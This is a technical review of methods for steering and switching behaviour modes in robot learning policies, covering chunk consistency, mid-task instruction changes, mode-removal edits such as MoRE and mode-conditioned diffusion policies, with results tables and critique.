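*SEAM* (2026) gives the example of an object that a robot can grasp from above or from the side. One chunk may begin a grasp from above and the next may continue with a grasp from the side. If both chunks choose independently among $M$ modes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the chance that they choose differently is

$$P_{\text{switch}}=1-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i^2$$

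With equally likely modes this becomes $1-1/M$, the formula in *IntentVLA* (2026), which gives 50% for two modes and 75% for four.

Real policies can jump much less often, because the arm has moved by the time of the next chunk and the new observation usually favours the side the arm is on. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) counted the jumps in a simulated obstacle task. With independent noise, 3.97% of consecutive chunks changed route while passing the same obstacle. Linking each chunk's noise to the previous chunk's lowered this to 3.17%, and the success rate rose from 73.1% to 79.0%. If a run has 20 opportunities to jump and the jumps are independent, 56% of runs would still contain at least one jump at the higher rate and 47% at the lower.

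Slow computation makes the jumps more abrupt. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes an arm whose current chunk goes above an obstacle while the next one goes below it. The policy takes seven time steps to compute the new chunk, and by then the arm is well on its way over the top. Switching to the new chunk would require a sudden, large acceleration. Averaging the overlapping chunks is a common way to smooth such changes, but here too the average leads towards the obstacle.

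### Keeping a new chunk consistent with the old one

One early remedy was Bidirectional Decoding (BID), which Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, built on choosing among samples. At every time step, the policy proposes several chunks, and BID measures how far each one departs from the chunk it chose a step earlier:

$$\mathcal L_B=\sum_{\tau=0}^{l-1}\rho^{\tau}\,\bigl\lVert a^{\text{new}}_{t+\tau}-a^{\text{old}}_{t+\tau}\bigr\rVert$$

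The sum runs over the $l$ overlapping steps, and $\rho$ is a decay factor that gives later steps less weight. A second score favours chunks close to the policy's other samples and far from samples from an early, undertrained version of the policy. The robot executes the first action of the chunk with the best combined score.

The tests on Push-T show why consistency matters. The table gives a policy's success rates when it executed each chunk before replanning and when it replanned at every step, with increasingly large random disturbances added to its actions.

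| | No disturbance | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes the chunk, one sample | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Executes the chunk, BID | 66.1% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
| Replans every step, one sample | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Replans every step, BID | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Without disturbances, constant replanning lowered the policy's success rate by 15 percentage points, and BID recovered about a third of that loss. With disturbances, replanning worked better because an action chunk soon stops fitting the situation. In seven simulated tasks with diffusion policies that replanned at every step, BID with 16 samples raised the success rate by a relative 32%. In 20 trials per method on a real arm that had to pick up a moving cup, BID succeeded twice as often as any alternative.

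Real-Time Chunking (RTC), the method of Black and colleagues, instead builds the consistency into the denoising. The robot continues with its old chunk while the policy computes the next one. If that takes $d$ time steps, the robot will certainly execute the next $d$ old actions, so RTC treats them as fixed and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. It does this with gradient guidance, using the old chunk as the goal. The weight on old action $i$, counted from 0, is

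$$W_i=\begin{cases}1 & i<d\\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d\le i<H-s\\[6pt] 0 & i\ge H-s\end{cases}\qquad c_i=\frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

Here $H$ is the length of a chunk and $s$ is the number of actions the robot executes between computations. With $H=16$, $s=5$ and $d=4$, actions 0 to 3 have full weight. The weight falls to 0.71 for action 4, 0.19 for action 7 and 0.01 for action 10. The last five actions are unconstrained because the old chunk doesn't extend that far. Black and colleagues found that fixing only the first $d$ actions was often too weak to stop the new chunk from changing strategy, especially when $d$ was small.

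RTC handled delay better than BID on 12 fast simulated tasks, such as throwing and catching, with 2,048 rollouts per setting. Its lead grew as the delay increased. Averaging chunks did badly even without delay.

The real-world tests used π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, over 480 episodes. RTC completed more work per minute than pausing between chunks did. The difference was statistically significant once the researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, which didn't slow RTC. With the same added delays, averaging made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger their safety stop. RTC's guidance raised the computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) avoids this increase by training the policy to handle delays.

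Black and colleagues measured speed and success, but not how often the policy changed mode. RTC was faster even after they subtracted the pauses. This suggests that it made fewer mistakes, but smoother movement within one mode could also explain the extra speed.

### When consistency gets in the way

Both methods treat the old chunk as evidence of what the robot should do next, which is wrong after a change of instruction. For example, if the policy responds weakly to a new instruction, 2 of 16 proposed chunks might move the robot towards the new object while 14 continue towards the old one. BID's consistency score ranks the 14 higher, and its second score is unlikely to help because it compares candidates mainly with samples that resemble the old plan.

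Liu and colleagues warn that consistency alone can prolong a poor plan, for instance after an object moves unexpectedly, and they added the second score to correct this. But that score is used to find the best version of the current strategy, so it can't show that the operator now wants a different one.

RTC slows a switch between modes in two ways. The robot executes the fixed actions before the new chunk is ready, so a new instruction can't change them. At the longest delay tested, about 16 steps of 20 milliseconds, the instruction would have no effect for a third of a second. The decreasing weights then keep pulling the new chunk towards the old plan. An operator could allow a more abrupt change by setting these weights to zero whenever the instruction changes and keeping only the fixed actions, but neither set of experiments changed the instruction during a run.

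### Why a new instruction can fail halfway

Even without such resistance, a VLA may not follow a new instruction once it is under way. In *ReSteer* (RSS 2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues interrupted three VLAs with a new instruction at various points in the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which all take place in one simulated scene. Each VLA completed over 90% of single tasks from the usual start, but after a switch, average success was 40% for π0.5, 30% for MolmoAct and 25% for OpenVLA-OFT.

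Chen and colleagues trace this to how people record demonstrations. Each one has a single instruction from start to finish. At the start, the same scene leads to ten different movements, so the policy has to use the instruction. Once the hand is next to the oven door, every demonstration in the data closes the door, and the policy can predict the action from the image alone. They measure this with the conditional mutual information between action $A$ and instruction $L$ at a state $s$:

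$$I(A;L\mid S=s)=H(A\mid S=s)-H(A\mid S=s,L)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the action is. If two equally likely instructions lead to entirely different actions, the value is $\ln 2=0.69$ nats. If the policy acts the same way under both, the value is zero, and a switch at that state can't work. Across the policies tested, the value correlated with success after a switch ($r=0.74$). A high value doesn't guarantee success, since the instruction can also change one wrong action into another.

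In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a state a "task island" if a policy fails from there at a task it can do reliably from the usual start. They let OpenVLA-OFT begin one task, then gave it each of the ten instructions at successive points and recorded whether the hand reached the right object. At the start, all ten worked. Later, a robot approaching the bowl could still follow the four instructions about the bowl, but most of the others failed. In one task, the number of instructions that worked fell from ten to two and then rose to four, so the arm's position matters more than the time elapsed.

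They also measured how far an arm can be from a demonstrated approach before the policy fails. Offsetting the arm by up to 30 mm or tilting the gripper by up to about 20 degrees made little difference. Rolling the wrist by up to 0.5 radians was harmless in one direction, but rolling it by 0.15 radians in the other lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. The arm is often far outside these limits when it finishes a task. Depending on the task just completed, the gripper's average tilt was 31 to 98 degrees away from what the next task needed, and the next task succeeded less often when this error was larger.

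### Steering the arm back to a workable start

Causeway, the remedy of Qingzi Wang and colleagues, is a form of activation steering. It moves the arm to a position from which the policy can do the new task, then lets the policy continue by itself. It takes a target position $p^\star$ and orientation from the new task's demonstrations, shortly before the hand touches the object. If the hand is at $p$, the direction to the target is $u=(p^\star-p)/\lVert p^\star-p\rVert$. The score of a chunk with movements $a_1,\dots,a_H$ is its total movement in that direction:

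$$J=\Bigl\langle \sum_{h=1}^{H}a_h,\;u\Bigr\rangle$$

The computer works backwards through the frozen network to find the small change $\delta$ in a layer's activations that would raise $J$ fastest, and adds a fixed amount of it to every action token. Steering on two similar scores corrects the gripper's tilt and roll. Near the target, the steering continues for at most 15 steps.

Unlike Buurmeijer and colleagues' observer-based method, this method needs no labelled activations, because the direction comes from the network itself. It still requires demonstrations, a choice of layers for each VLA and suitable steering strengths. The researchers used three settings for π0.5, including one for two preceding tasks that left the wrist at a bad angle, so they partly fitted the method to the benchmark.

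The main test covered 71 pairs of tasks with different objects. The instruction changed at step 30, at step 60 or after the first task was complete, for a total of 5,112 trials per model. The table gives the average success rate on the second task.

| | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction only | 26.0% | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| Exaggerated difference between instructions | 27.6% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
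| Difference in activations between instructions | 25.0% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Causeway | 61.6% | 64.5% | 47.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT's 3.4% is far below the 25% that Chen and colleagues measured, but their average also includes two easier cases, early interruptions and pairs of tasks with the same object.

The second row uses DeLock's guidance formula, which can amplify a weak response to the new instruction. But just before contact, that response had fallen to 1–10% of its original size. The difference between the instructions also contains no information about where the arm should go first.

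Qingzi Wang and colleagues argue that steering has to act on the activations, because adding the same correction directly to π0.5's output raised success only to 28.5%. Their other comparisons weaken this argument. On OpenVLA-OFT, they tested an ordinary controller that took over from the policy, turned the wrist, and then moved the arm to the target. It reached 73.7% success, against Causeway's 64.5%. They don't consider it a fair competitor because it needs external control and a hand-designed path. But Causeway also follows a hand-designed schedule, and the controller needs little beyond the target and the arm's present pose. Adding a correction to π0.5's output may have failed because the policy's own actions still opposed it.

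Causeway did beat this controller when the first task was already complete, by 55.9% to 48.0%. Placing the arm directly in a good starting position achieved only 49.4% in that case, compared with over 93% for earlier switches. A completed task has also changed the scene, which moving the arm can't undo.

On a real arm with π0.5, the researchers tested seven pairs of tasks, with five trials per pair at each switching moment. Causeway raised success from 43% to 100% when the switch came during the approach, from 14% to 94% just before the grasp, and from 17% to 83% after the first task. Computing took about 2.5 times as long while the steering was active. Because the steering target is fixed in advance, large changes in the scene can make it fail, as they did with replayed activations. With Causeway, however, the policy responds to its cameras again after the handoff.

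### Training on switches

ReSteer changes the policy's weights, so it is an alternative to steering as this report defines it. It adds examples of switching tasks mid-movement, which the training data lacks. It starts from a state in task A where the instruction has little influence and searches the demonstrations of task B for a nearby state at the same stage (before the grasp, during transport or while placing). It joins the two states with a straight movement and then continues with task B. The policy trains on these examples, attempts more switches, and trains again on the attempts that succeeded.

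In simulation this raised π0.5's average success after a switch by 11 percentage points, but about half of the switches still failed. The gains were largest late in a task, when the original policy performed worst. The added data was 64% of the size of the original dataset. Training on switches between only five pairs of tasks raised success on those switches by 3.9 points and on others by 3.7, so a developer may not need examples of every pair.

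The real-world test used a kitchen scene with four tasks. Fine-tuning π0.5 on human demonstrations alone gave 90% success on single tasks and 33% after a switch. With ReSteer, these figures were 85% and 73%, and Chen and colleagues report the gain after a switch as a 2.2-fold improvement. Their detailed results for five switches average 40% without ReSteer and 93% with it. The ratio is similar but the success rates are much higher, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues applied the extra round of training on successful attempts only to the two weakest switches. They also trained the ReSteer policy on more data than the baseline, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from switching examples and how much from additional data.

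Chen and colleagues caution that some switches are unsafe, such as releasing an object over a fragile surface, and suggest that a robot should sometimes wait or ask first. If the instruction changes while the hand is holding the wrong object, Causeway opens the gripper before doing anything else, so a robot carrying a full cup across a room would drop it.

### Putting the steps of a task in a new order

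An operator may also want the same steps in a different order. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* presents ReStruct, a method that does this for policies with two parts. A state machine tracks the phase of the task, such as reaching or grasping, and suggests an action. A neural network controller then adjusts that action to the current observation.

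A vision-language model translates a preference such as "pick the red cube first" into a second state machine, which accepts only sequences that satisfy the preference. ReStruct keeps the controller frozen and combines the two machines so that a step is possible only if both allow it.

A logically valid sequence can still fail physically. Grasping a can from above works for dropping it into a bin, but may stop the hand from fitting into a low shelf. ReStruct therefore replays stored demonstrations through the combined machine and discards those that break the new rules. The controller receives the actions from the remaining demonstrations as suggestions.

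Reconnecting through the replay raised the share of trials that finished in the preferred way from 14.1% to 98.4% in a cube-stacking task and from 64.1% to 95.3% in peg insertion. On CALVIN, ReStruct completed four prescribed sequences of five skills in 77% to 94% of trials. The VLA from which the researchers extracted the state machine completed them in 39% to 61% of trials, and in 52% to 88% after fine-tuning on those sequences.

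The frozen controller may still fail to switch modes. In a task of pushing several T-shaped blocks in order, only 34% to 50% of trials followed the preference. The researchers explain that the new suggestions favour the new mode, while the observation draws the controller back towards what it originally learned. The method also depends on a correct translation of the preference, and converting an ordinary policy into this two-part form reduces performance somewhat.

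Any sequence of steps also needs a reliable signal that each step is finished. Sano and Itoga (2026) point out in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* that a badly timed handoff causes failures in later steps.

### Two stable systems can be unstable together

Control engineers have long known that switching can cause failures that neither behaviour has on its own. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, introduced mathematical tools for analysing such systems, and a well-known example of his uses just two matrices. A point $(x,y)$ moves according to one of

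$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\-100&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&100\\-10&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

where the matrix times the position gives the velocity. Both have eigenvalues $-1\pm 31.6i$. The negative real part means that under either matrix alone, the point spirals clockwise into the origin, shrinking by 18% per turn.

The spirals are stretched, however. Under $A_1$ the point follows a shrinking version of the ellipse $10x^2+y^2=\text{constant}$, which is tall and narrow. A point that starts at $(1,0)$ reaches the vertical axis after a quarter turn, which takes 0.05 time units. Without shrinkage it would be at $(0,-\sqrt{10})$, 3.16 units from the origin. The shrinkage over that time is 5%, which reduces the distance to 3.01. If $A_2$ then takes over, its ellipses are wide and flat, so the next quarter turn brings the point back to the horizontal axis and again triples its distance.

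If the system uses $A_1$ whenever $x$ and $y$ have opposite signs and $A_2$ whenever they have the same sign, the point always follows the part of each ellipse that leads away from the origin. After a full turn it is $3.01^4\approx 82$ times as far from the origin as at the start. Switching this way makes the system unstable, even though each matrix is stable on its own.

Switching less often prevents this. Suppose that each mode $i$ has a function $V_i$ that measures the distance from the goal and shrinks at a rate of at least $2\lambda$ while that mode is active, so $\dot V_i\le-2\lambda V_i$. Suppose also that no two of these functions ever differ by more than a factor $\mu$, so $V_i\le\mu V_j$ at every state. In a time $t$ with $N$ switches, the measure then changes by a factor of at most

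$$\mu^{N}e^{-2\lambda t}$$

If the average time between switches is $\tau$, then $N$ is about $t/\tau$, and the factor becomes $e^{(\ln\mu/\tau-2\lambda)t}$. It shrinks to zero if

$$\tau>\frac{\ln\mu}{2\lambda}$$

This is the average dwell-time condition. In the example, $V_1=10x^2+y^2$ and $V_2=x^2+10y^2$, which gives $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=10$. The system is guaranteed to be stable if it stays in each mode for more than $\ln 10/2=1.15$ time units on average. The unstable version switches every 0.05 units, 23 times as often as the condition allows.

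The example suggests that testing each mode of a learned policy separately is not enough to establish that switching between them will work. Tests with regularly repeated switches may not be enough either. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that a system can settle under every repeating pattern of switches and still not be stable under arbitrary ones.

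The dwell-time condition can't certify such a policy, though. Nobody knows suitable functions $V_i$ for a VLA, so $\lambda$ and $\mu$ have no known values. The condition also assumes that all modes lead to the same resting point, but pressing a button and putting a bowl on a plate end in different places. And it requires every mode to make progress from wherever the previous one stopped, which a policy on a task island fails to do. For such a policy, waiting longer before switching may make success less likely. When OpenVLA-OFT received only a new instruction, it succeeded in 5.1% of switches at step 30, 2.9% at step 60 and 2.2% after the first task was complete.

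## Changing the weights instead: removing a mode, or training in a mode input

Steering is most useful when the wanted mode changes between tasks or from moment to moment. If a robot should never hand over a knife blade-first, there is no need to switch modes, and steering would leave the blade-first movement in the network, where a faulty guide could bring it back. The two main alternatives are to edit a trained policy so that it stops using a mode, or to train the policy from the start with an extra input that selects the mode.

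### Redirecting a policy in a few hundred steps

Hao Wang and colleagues propose an editing method called Mode Redirection (MoRE) in *Behavior Uncloning*. It needs a policy that has learned several modes, along with recordings labelled by mode, such as "handle-first" and "blade-first". The operator chooses a set $S$ of acceptable modes.

MoRE first trains a small classifier to recognise the mode from a single moment of a recording. For a diffusion policy, the classifier takes the observation and the policy's prediction of the action chunk, made from a noisy copy of the recorded chunk. For the VLA π0.5, it takes the average of the last-layer activations in the vision-language part. Both inputs depend on the policy's weights, so MoRE can use the classifier's gradient to find which change to the weights would make the classifier predict a different mode. DynaGuide uses a gradient in a similar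 way, but applies it to every new chunk at deployment, whereas MoRE applies it to the weights during a short period of training.

The classifier then stays fixed while the policy trains on the loss

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{x\in D_{\text{wanted}}}\bigl[\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}(x;\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{retain}}+\gamma\,\underbrace{\mathbb E_{x\in D_{\text{unwanted}},\;q_{m(x)}<\tau}\Bigl[-\log\sum_{i\in S}q_i\Bigr]}_{\text{redirect}}$$

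Here $q_i$ is the probability the classifier gives to mode $i$, and $m(x)$ is the labelled mode of moment $x$. The retain loss is the policy's original training loss, computed only on recordings in acceptable modes. The redirect loss is computed on moments from the unwanted recordings and falls as the classifier gives more probability to the acceptable modes. Its weight $\gamma$ is small, for instance 0.002 on Push-Wall.

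Suppose the classifier assigns 40% and 20% to two acceptable modes and 40% to an unwanted one. The redirect loss is $-\ln 0.6=0.51$. Its gradient lowers the unwanted mode's score and raises the acceptable modes' scores, the first twice as strongly as the second. The redirect loss therefore doesn't keep the acceptable modes in balance, and only the retain loss protects the rarer one.

The condition $q_{m(x)}<\tau$ is a mask meant to limit redirection to moments that the modes still share, when the robot could go either way. Once the robot has gone left round an obstacle, pushing its next action to the right could only spoil the movement. Wang and colleagues set $\tau=0.5$, so a moment passes the mask only if the classifier gives its labelled mode a probability below one half.

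With two modes, the wanted mode has more than half the probability whenever the unwanted mode has less than half. The redirect loss therefore acts only at moments in unwanted recordings where the classifier already assigns the wanted mode the higher probability. It reinforces a tendency the policy already has at those moments, and more moments may pass the mask as the weights change.

The edit takes fewer than 500 gradient steps for each choice of $S$. The operator then discards the classifier, and the edited policy runs in the same way and at the same speed as the original.

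### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested MoRE on the same four tasks they used to test DynaGuide. They compared it with contrastive preference learning (CPL), which updates a policy's weights from examples of preferred and rejected behaviour, and with training a new policy on only the demonstrations in the wanted mode. Each cell gives the in-mode success rate, then the task completion rate, averaged over the target modes.

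| Task | Original policy | CPL | MoRE | Retrained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 50.0%, 100% | 90.3%, 94.0% | 98.3%, 98.7% | 100%, 100% |
| Push-Wall | 37.0%, 74.0% | 50.7%, 53.0% | 80.7%, 80.7% | 78.0%, 78.0% |
| Push-Pillars | 21.5%, 86.0% | 49.5%, 57.0% | 72.3%, 80.7% | 72.5%, 75.0% |
| Quadruped | 50.0%, 100% | 67.7%, 80.7% | 84.3%, 84.7% | 100%, 100% |

MoRE beat CPL on every task, and DynaGuide never exceeded 70.0%. The average gain over the original policy is 44 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives this as the average across eight simulated and real tasks, but it matches the average for the four simulated ones.

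The original quadruped policy always reached its goal, but on the wrong side in half of the runs. After the edit, it almost never finished on the wrong side, but it failed to finish 15% of runs. It completed 95.3% of runs when the target was "left" and 74.0% when it was "right". Whether the edit is an improvement depends on which failure is worse. A robot that abandons a handover is less dangerous than one that completes it blade-first, but a delivery robot that fails to arrive in a quarter of runs may be worse than one that takes the wrong path.

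Both losses were necessary on this task. Training with the retain loss alone kept completion at 100% but left in-mode success at 49.0%, so a few hundred more steps on demonstrations of the wanted mode did not change the route. With the redirect loss alone, in-mode success fell to 27.0% and completion to 53.0%.

The mask's threshold made little difference on Push-Wall, where in-mode success was 80.3% with $\tau=0.2$ and 80.7% with both 0.5 and 0.7. Removing the mask lowered it to 72.7%, which supports the concern about redirecting a robot that has already committed to a mode. With $\tau=0.2$, however, the redirect loss applies only at moments when the classifier already gives the wanted mode more than 80%, so it has little left to change. Either very little redirection is enough on Push-Wall, or the retain loss accounts for most of the success there. A run with the retain loss alone would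 show which, but Wang and colleagues published one only for the quadruped.

Filtered retraining is the obvious baseline because the new policy never learns from an unwanted example. It did far better than MoRE on the quadruped and about as well on Push-Wall and Push-Pillars. Filtering can hurt performance because it discards data that could have taught the robot skills common to all routes. Push-Pillars had 120 demonstrations for four routes, so if they were evenly divided, each retrained policy learned from about 30. The retrained policies had a completion rate of 75.0%, compared with 86.0% for the policy trained on all 120 demonstrations.

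MoRE can also work without the original demonstrations. On Push-T, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 of the policy's own rollouts by direction and used them for the edit. In-mode success rose from 48.0% to 88.0% (98.0% for "right" and 78.0% for "left"), ten percentage points less than with demonstrations. The demonstrations had an advantage because the researchers had selected the ones with the clearest modes.

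### Whether the unwanted mode is gone

In-mode success can't answer this question, because it falls both when the robot fails and when it succeeds in the wrong way. Subtracting it from the completion rate gives the share of runs that finished in an unwanted mode:

| Policy and task | Modes to keep | Original | MoRE | Retrained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, Push-T | 1 of 2 | 50.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
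| Diffusion, Push-Wall | 1 of 2 | 37.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion, Quadruped | 1 of 2 | 50.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Diffusion, Push-Pillars | 1 of 4 | 64.5% | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| π0.5, Push-Wall | 1 of 2 | 41.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| π0.5, Push-Pillars | 1 of 4 | 61.5% | 28.0% | 2.0% |
| π0.5, Push-Pillars | 2 of 4 | 41.0% | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| π0.5, Push-Pillars | 3 of 4 | 20.5% | 10.5% | 1.0% |

For diffusion policies with two modes, the edit almost eliminated the unwanted one. With four routes, results differed widely between targets, which the average doesn't show. For one target, a middle route, the robot finished by another route in 42 of 150 runs. For each of the other three targets, this happened in at most five runs.

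The results for π0.5 are much weaker. Its last row is the case most like the knife, where one behaviour is unacceptable and all the others are fine. On average, the robot took the unwanted route in about a fifth of all runs before the MoRE edit and a tenth afterwards, while filtered retraining nearly eliminated it. Wang and colleagues report the MoRE result as a rise in in-mode success from 61.5% to 72.0%, which is correct but makes it hard to see how often the unwanted route still occurs.

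These figures also leave out runs in which the robot started on an unwanted route and then failed. Such a run could still be dangerous if the robot were holding a knife.

When an edit is meant to keep several modes, in-mode success doesn't measure whether all of them remain. If $S$ contains "left" and "right" and the edited robot always goes left, it still scores 100%. The published results for two and three acceptable modes don't give the split between them. A count of each mode after the edit would be useful, because the redirect loss favours the likelier acceptable mode.

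### The knife handover on a real arm

The real-world tests used a Franka arm and 40 demonstrations of each mode. Three tasks used diffusion policies, and the knife handover used π0.5. The table gives the results after editing, from 10 trials per target for the bottle task and 20 per target for the other tasks.

| Task | Target | In-mode success | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a knife | Left (hand) | 85% | 85% |
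| | Right (box) | 75% | 75% |
| Place a bottle | Left | 90% | 90% |
| | Middle | 100% | 100% |
| | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Avoid an obstacle with a block | Left | 85% | 85% |
| | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Hand over a knife | Handle-first | 60% | 75% |
| | Blade-first | 80% | 95% |

In another test with the bottle, two of the three positions were acceptable. The edit raised in-mode success from 50% to 100%, averaged over two choices of which pair was acceptable.

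The diffusion policies never completed a run in the wrong mode. The handover, the method's motivating example, had the worst result. After an edit meant to make the robot pass the knife handle-first, 15 of 20 handovers succeeded, 12 of them handle-first and three blade-first. Twenty trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the three blade-first handovers show that the edit had not removed the mode.

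Wang and colleagues caution that MoRE is a way to control modes "rather than a certified safety layer". Their handover results are even stronger grounds for this caution. A robot that hands people knives would need a separate safeguard, such as a check on the knife's orientation before the arm extends.

### A satisfied classifier and an unchanged movement

The edits may work less well on π0.5 because its classifier receives activations from before the action expert, the part that produces the movement. The redirect loss can change those activations without the action expert responding. In a diffusion policy, the classifier receives the predicted action, so the loss can fall only if that action changes or the classifier misclassifies it.

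*Foundation + Edited Checkpoints*, a set of working notes published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes this failure in draft edits of a π0.5 knife policy. The notes report that an edit based only on such activations raised the classifier's probability for the target mode to 0.998 but shifted the predicted actions by at most 0.04, when "left" and "right" actions were 0.61 apart. The notes suggest that the vision-language part had learned to produce activations that the classifier assigned to the target mode, while the action expert went on producing the original movements.

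A draft that also gave the classifier the action did better, but after 100 steps it had shifted the actions towards the target by 0.053, only about 9% of the distance between the modes. With further training, the actions moved the wrong way. These were not the final published policies, and the notes contain no robot trials of the edited versions. The results are still a clear reason not to test an edit with the classifier that produced it. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their published evaluation by identifying the mode from the robot's path or end position in simulation and from people's annotations on the real arm.

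### Training a policy with a route code

A developer who expects preferences to change can train the policy before deployment to accept a choice of mode as an input. *From Noise to Control* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes Parameterized Diffusion Policy (PDP), in which the denoiser receives a short list of numbers $z$ along with the observation. Each $z$ stands for a way of doing the task, and similar ways are meant to have similar values of $z$.

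Nobody has to label the demonstrations by mode. An encoder network turns each demonstration into a code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the demonstration from it, so that the code keeps the necessary information. A further loss makes distances between codes match distances between movements:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{geo}}=\mathbb E_{i,j}\Bigl[\bigl(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert-\kappa\,d(X_i,X_j)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

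Here $X_i$ is the path of demonstration $i$, $\kappa$ is a constant that sets the scale, and $d$ is a smoothed version of dynamic time warping. Dynamic time warping pairs up the points of two paths in order, and can pair one point with several points on the other path. The distance is the smallest sum of gaps between paired points that any such pairing gives. For example, if a path is a list of sideways positions, $(0,1,2)$ and $(0,0,1,2)$ are at distance 0, because the second differs only in starting later. The paths $(0,1,2)$ and $(0,-1,-2)$, which go to opposite sides, are at distance 6.

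This measure ignores speed by design, so the geometry loss gives fast and slow runs along the same path nearly the same code. This makes $z$ suitable for choosing a route but probably not a speed.

The code enters the denoiser at many layers. At each of them, small networks compute a gain and an offset from $z$ and apply them to the activations $h$:

$$h\leftarrow\gamma(z)\odot h+\beta(z)$$

The steering policy for the quadrotors also used gains and offsets, but it had to learn how an already trained network would respond to them. This design trains the denoiser together with the gains and offsets. It succeeded in 100% of runs on a drawer-closing task and 82.5% on a cup-grasping task, while adding $z$ to the input instead gave 82.5% and 25.0%. Renhao Zhang and colleagues explain that the denoiser often ignores a code supplied that way. A mode input alone therefore doesn't guarantee control,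 since the policy can ignore it as a VLA can ignore its instruction.

### Fitting the code to one demonstration

At deployment, the operator gives PDP one successful demonstration of the desired behaviour. The encoder converts it into an initial estimate of $z$, and gradient descent then adjusts $z$ so that the frozen denoiser predicts the demonstrated actions as accurately as possible. For long tasks, each phase, such as reaching or carrying, can have its own $z$. Choosing $z$ is a form of steering, but it requires a policy that was trained with $z$ as an input.

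The tests used barriers to block some of the learned modes, or removed some of the handles the robot could use to grasp a cup. In the first two scenes of each task, only one learned mode still worked, so the robot had to choose that mode to complete the task. In the third, no learned mode worked, and the robot had to follow a new path shown in the single demonstration.

Across four simulated tasks with three such scenes each, PDP succeeded in 92.0% of runs on average. An ordinary diffusion policy reached 21.5% when the researchers searched for input noise that would reproduce the demonstration. This test of noise steering differs from DSRL's because the search had one demonstration to match and no practice runs to learn from.

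The closest competitor was VQ-BeT, a policy that represents behaviour with discrete codes. It averaged 64.6% when given waypoints from the demonstration as goals. Renhao Zhang and colleagues write that all the other methods fail when no learned mode works, but their own results contradict this, since VQ-BeT succeeded in 100%, 76% and 70% of such runs on three of the four tasks, though in none on the fourth. PDP's advantage is its reliability across tasks, with at least 82.5% on all four.

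On a real arm that had to open a drawer, PDP succeeded in all five trials in each of four scenes. The ordinary diffusion policy also succeeded in all five trials in the original scene, but in only three, one and two of five in the scenes with changed constraints. Across those three changed scenes, PDP succeeded in 15 of 15 trials and the ordinary policy in 6 of 15. The difference is large, but it comes from a single task, and five trials are too few to estimate the success rate in any one scene reliably.

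The ablations, run on the hardest scenes, show where the control comes from:

| Version of PDP | Closing a drawer | Grasping a cup |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, 100 fitting steps | 100% | 82.5% |
| Encoder's guess, no fitting | 98.3% | 61.7% |
| Random starting code, 100 fitting steps | 2.5% | 53.3% |
| No geometry loss | 11.7% | 62.5% |
| One fixed code per mode | 0% | 0% |

Success depends mostly on the encoder's first guess. When gradient descent starts from a random code instead, it rarely finds the right one for the drawer, even in a space where similar movements lie close together. An operator who can't demonstrate the wanted path would therefore have to try codes from earlier demonstrations. Fixed codes scored zero because these scenes require a path that none of them represents. Two fixed codes might be enough for choosing between handle-first and blade-first.

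A continuous code also allows intermediate values. Renhao Zhang and colleagues moved $z$ gradually from one group of demonstrations to another and obtained smoothly changing paths that nobody had demonstrated. This is how PDP can cope with a blocked path. But a path halfway between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right may run through the obstacle, the same problem that averaging causes in ordinary imitation. Zhang and colleagues warn in their impact statement that adapted behaviour should stay within or near what the demonstrations cover.

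### Speed, quality and gait as inputs

Some preferences are easier to state than to demonstrate. In an early example, *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) trained one policy for a four-legged robot with inputs for settings such as step frequency, body height and how high the feet swing. The policy learned through reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the requested gait, so it needed no labelled demonstrations. It trained on flat ground, and an operator could later adjust the inputs for other terrain, for instance by making the robot lift its feet higher.

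Policies that learn by imitation have to get this information from their recordings. π0.7, a VLA that Physical Intelligence described in April 2026, receives labels for speed and quality. A recording's duration gives a rough speed label with almost no effort, but a person or another model has to judge quality. With these labels, a developer can keep the slow or clumsy demonstrations that filtered retraining would have to discard, and still ask for fast, good work at deployment.

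A policy trained with mode labels can also learn whatever else varies with the label. If operators worked fastest on easy scenes, a policy might associate "fast" with the movements that suit easy scenes and make them in a crowded one. Some tasks may also have no demonstrations in a given mode. For tasks demonstrated in only one mode, Apple's *MoMo*, a policy that accepts a requested motion mode, carried over a mode learned on other tasks while largely preserving success. That would save developers from recording every task in every mode.

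### Choosing between an edit, an input and steering

Both alternatives are computationally faster than DynaGuide, but steering does not always slow a policy much. The observer-based method of Buurmeijer and colleagues barely slowed π0.5. PDP does its extra computation before the run starts, and ten fitting steps gave nearly the same results as 100.

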